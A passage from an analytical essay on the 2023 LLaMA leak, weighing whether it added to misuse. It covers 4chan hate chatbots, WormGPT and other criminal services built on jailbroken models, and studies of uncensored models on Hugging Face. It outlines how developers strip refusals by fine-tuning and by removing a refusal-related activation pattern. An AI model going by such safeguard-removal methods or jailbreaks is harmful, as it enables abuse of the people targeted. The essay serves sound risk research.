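An answer to the third question would have been especially useful, since Meta was better placed than almost anyone to look for machine-written spam on Facebook and Instagram. Mark Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter, according to VentureBeat, and Meta does not appear to have published a reply. A week later, VentureBeat relayed a report that Meta was preparing a commercial version of LLaMA.

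The senators' comparison with ChatGPT is weak evidence of the leak's effect, because GPT-J was also an alternative. Like LLaMA, it was a base model without refusal training, so it would also have produced the note, though probably a less convincing one. The senators also acknowledged that people had already misused ChatGPT for phishing, malware and fraud.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's test

In a March essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had argued that such warnings were wrong about what holds spammers and propagandists back. They agreed with the philosopher Seth Lazar that lies are already cheap to produce. A propagandist still has to get people to see and believe them, and a spammer has to find the few people who will fall for a scam. If writing makes up 5% of a campaign's costs, a model that writes for free cuts those costs by only 5%.

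For spam, Narayanan and Kapoor relied partly on a paper by Cormac Herley, who argued that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose so that only the most gullible people reply. Jenna Burrell, who had spent years researching the subject on the ground, objected that scammers' stories had become more plausible over time, the opposite of what Herley's theory predicts. Narayanan and Kapoor later added a correction, accepting this as a compelling reason not to rely on Herley. That weakens their case on spam but not on propaganda. They also thought that a model's ability to hold a personalised conversation was probably the biggest threat, so they were closer to Ladish than their headline suggests.

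They distinguished malicious use, which aims to harm the recipient, from misuse by people trying to save time or make money, such as students who cheat. OpenAI can't stop students from using ChatGPT for essays, so cheating doesn't depend on open models. Malicious use might depend on them, because a commercial service can refuse or ban a user.

GPT-J had been available for years, and they knew of no documented malicious use of such models outside a research study. They said people should rethink the risk if there were still no reports "in the next few months". They would count it against open models if criminals used language models to write malware for real attacks, or if open models enabled more of this than ChatGPT did.

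### Chatbots made with LLaMA

Reports of misuse did appear, though not of the kind Ladish had predicted. *'RedPilled AI'* (Siegel, 2023) describes 4chan users sharing guides to running the leaked model and, within two weeks, altering it to produce antisemitic conspiracy theories. Others made chatbots that caricatured a Black woman and a left-wing activist, or that wrote scenes of extreme violence. Siegel feared that such chatbots could draw people further into extremism, but the evidence is limited to screenshots of the models' output and doesn't show any effect on readers.

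These users made some of the characters with Character.AI, a commercial chatbot site, as well as LLaMA. For material that a commercial site would block, they could have used GPT-J, though its writing was clumsier. Meta would probably not have approved most of these users for access, so this is one of the few cases where the leak itself clearly helped.

By June, hobbyists were also sharing "uncensored" chatbots such as Wizard-Vicuna. Siegel warned that such models could advise people on joining the Islamic State. Developers commonly make them by deleting the assistant's refusals from a set of example conversations and fine-tuning a base model on the rest. The method works on any base model, but LLaMA was the best one available to hobbyists that spring.

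The AI Incident Database's *Incident 578*, dated 26 June 2023, concerns "Allie", a LLaMA chatbot that allegedly acted out rape and abuse in text. The entry has no information on how Allie's maker got the weights. Futurism, summarising a Washington Post story, noted that people were already using various models for sexual role-play. Fortune (2024) reported that many sex chatbots ran on Llama 2 by January 2024. Makers of such chatbots therefore probably needed a leaked copy for only a few months, if they needed one at all.

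### Criminal chatbots

In 2023, sellers on underground forums began advertising chatbots for writing malware and phishing emails. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) studied 14 of these services, along with 198 similar projects on Poe and FlowGPT, two sites where people build chatbots on top of existing models. It identified the underlying model for seven of the services from source code, network traffic or the style of the model's answers. Six used OpenAI models and one used a derivative of Llama 2.

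Of the 198 projects, 180 used OpenAI's models and 16 used Anthropic's Claude. Many relied on "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to bypass a model's rules. The remaining two used Pygmalion-13B, a role-play model derived from either LLaMA or Llama 2. So at most two of the 205 services and projects with an identified model used one derived from the leaked weights.

This sample probably understates the use of LLaMA. Poe and FlowGPT offered mostly commercial models, and a criminal running LLaMA privately had no reason to advertise it. The researchers' test of writing style also compared answers with only six models, and LLaMA was not among them. But criminals had a good reason to prefer OpenAI, because two of its older models rarely refused requests and did better at malicious code and phishing than Pygmalion-13B or the Llama 2 derivative.

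WormGPT, the best-known of these services, appeared in July 2023, four months after the leak. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says it was reportedly a version of GPT-J that its creator had fine-tuned on data about malware. Someone selling tools to criminals was unlikely to worry about Meta's licence, so the choice of a 2021 model suggests that LLaMA offered little advantage for this purpose. (The creator may also have started work before the leak.)

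Lin and colleagues traced $28,325 in payments to WormGPT over less than two months. They paid for access themselves but never received it, and other buyers made the same complaint. The revenue is therefore evidence that people wanted a criminal chatbot, but it doesn't show that they did much harm with one.

The services they managed to test were not very effective. In a survey, 83 people recognised 78% of the chatbots' phishing emails, compared with 69% of those written before GPT-3.5. The chatbots also produced 22 working programs meant to exploit two software flaws, but none succeeded. The researchers found no match for the chatbots' output among real phishing emails, but they had only 71 to compare.

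A later study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), gives somewhat more reason to think the leak mattered. It identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, and the number of new ones rose from 42 in April 2023, just after the leak, to 872 in March 2025. But the study attributes the popularity of Llama's design mainly to Llama 2, and none of the ten most downloaded models descends from the first LLaMA. GPT-J alone had 5.9 million downloads. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* reported that sellers had moved to newer models by 2025.

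A military intelligence tool called ChatBIT could easily be wrongly attributed to the leak. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, report that researchers, some from institutes of China's army, built it on "Llama 2 13B". The article says Meta released that model in February 2023, which is when it released the first LLaMA. RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025) also names Llama 2, so the mistake is probably in the date, and the researchers could have downloaded the model from Meta.

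| Use | Model | Likely alternative | What the leak probably added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist chatbots on 4chan, 2023 | Leaked LLaMA, Character.AI | GPT-J | Better writing, for some months |
| "Allie", June 2023 | LLaMA, source unknown | GPT-J or MPT-7B | Perhaps better writing |
| Tinder profiles and messages, 2023 | LLaMA | ChatGPT | Very little |
| WormGPT, July 2023 | Reportedly GPT-J | Not needed | Nothing direct |
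| Seven other criminal services, 2023 | OpenAI models (six), Llama 2 derivative (one) | Not needed | Nothing direct |
| ChatBIT, 2024 | Probably Llama 2 | Not needed | Nothing direct |

### Spam, and what the missing reports show

Ladish correctly predicted machine-written spam. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) estimates that AI wrote 51% of spam by April 2025. Barracuda, a security company, calibrated its detector on emails from before ChatGPT's release, which people had almost certainly written. Such detectors make mistakes on single messages but, as Narayanan told a colleague in 2023, are much better at estimating totals.

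The timing offers little evidence that the leak caused the rise. DIGIT reports that the share rose continually from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and jumped in March 2024, a year after the leak. The detector can't identify which model wrote an email, so LLaMA could have contributed, but the rise could have happened without it.

The figures are also some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since spammers evidently found AI worth using even though text was already cheap to produce. But a higher share of AI-written spam does not necessarily mean more spam or more victims.

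Their prediction held up fairly well on the narrow question they posed. People used LLaMA to produce hateful and violent text, but the leak did not visibly lead to the wave of scams and disinformation. How much this proves depends on how likely investigators were to trace such campaigns to LLaMA. If they had a 5% chance of tracing any one campaign, there would be a 36% chance that they traced none out of 20 (0.95^20), but under a 1% chance that they traced none out of 100. The lack of reports is good evidence against very widespread misuse but weak evidence against a few cases, especially as people running LLaMA at home left no records with a company.

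### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Narayanan and 23 co-authors, including Meta's Joelle Pineau, developed this way of thinking in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They define marginal risk as the extra risk that open models create compared with closed models or older technology. Their method has six steps, which for phishing with LLaMA might go as follows:

1. Identify the threat. A criminal uses LLaMA to write personalised emails.
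2. Estimate the existing risk. Criminals already wrote such emails themselves or with OpenAI's models.
3. Consider existing defences. Email filters can catch phishing whether a person or a model wrote it.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. LLaMA wrote better than GPT-J, but a jailbroken commercial model was probably better still.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt. They could use LLaMA's output to improve their filters.
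6. State the uncertainties. Nobody knows how many criminals ran the model privately.

The method does not always favour openness. The paper rates the marginal risk as low for finding software flaws automatically, but considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because users can fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person. It also found that six of seven earlier studies of misuse left the analysis incomplete. Those six are therefore poor evidence of added danger, but their gaps do not show that the danger is small.

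The paper acknowledges that its method can't account for threats nobody has thought of, and it does not weigh risks against benefits. Another difficulty is that developers can keep improving a model after its release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a comparison on release day can't determine how much harm will follow, because later fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards.

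The baseline also changes with each release. Once LLaMA was public, people could judge Llama 2 against existing tools that included LLaMA, and Llama 2 then became part of the baseline for the next model. If each of ten releases raised some risk by 5% over the one before, each increase would look minor, but together they would raise the risk by 63%.

Commercial substitutes also differ from leaked weights because their owners can withdraw them. When OpenAI retired its two older models in January 2024, three of the criminal services in *Malla* stopped working. Meta could not have disabled a service this way if the service ran its own copy of LLaMA.

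### Safety research

Access to weights also helped people trying to make models safer. Research on models' internal workings requires weights, as do some studies of bias and security. A closed service's filters can also interfere with research. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* gives the example of researchers who needed a model without safety filters to simulate human behaviour online, including abusive posts.

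The leak probably mattered mainly to independent safety researchers and to people still waiting for Meta's reply, since most university researchers were eligible for access. Safety research can also help both people trying to prevent misuse and people attempting it. Researchers working with other open models found that refusals depend largely on a single pattern in a model's internal activity. Lin and colleagues counted 548 models from which developers had removed that pattern so that the models would stop refusing requests.

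### Leaks of stronger models

LLaMA's record is a reasonable guide to leaks of models weaker than the ones criminals can already use, but a poor guide to a leak of one of the strongest models of 2026. A leak helps with a harmful task only to the extent that the leaked model is more useful for it than the best alternative, whose usefulness is reduced by refusals and the effort of getting around them.

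For writing phishing emails in 2023, *b* was probably higher than *c*, because OpenAI's models were better and criminals could get them to cooperate. For racist role-play, LLaMA was somewhat better than GPT-J, so the leak added a little. If a company's best unreleased model leaked, it might have no comparable alternative for any task. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends the most intensive checks for open releases that surpass the best closed models. The same concern applies to a leak, but no one can decide whether the model passes those checks before it gets out.

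Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about cheap text also doesn't cover everything a stronger model might do. A propagandist with better writing would still need to find an audience. But a model that could find and exploit software flaws by itself would do work that currently takes skilled people. The failed exploits of 2023 are not evidence about what such a model could achieve. A very large model would probably need data-centre hardware, which would exclude most hobbyists but not governments or well-funded criminal groups.

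Waiting a few months for reports of harm was a sensible way to learn whether the LLaMA leak affected misuse, because the model was only modestly better than what people already had. With a much more dangerous model, the reports could come too late, since nobody can recall leaked copies.
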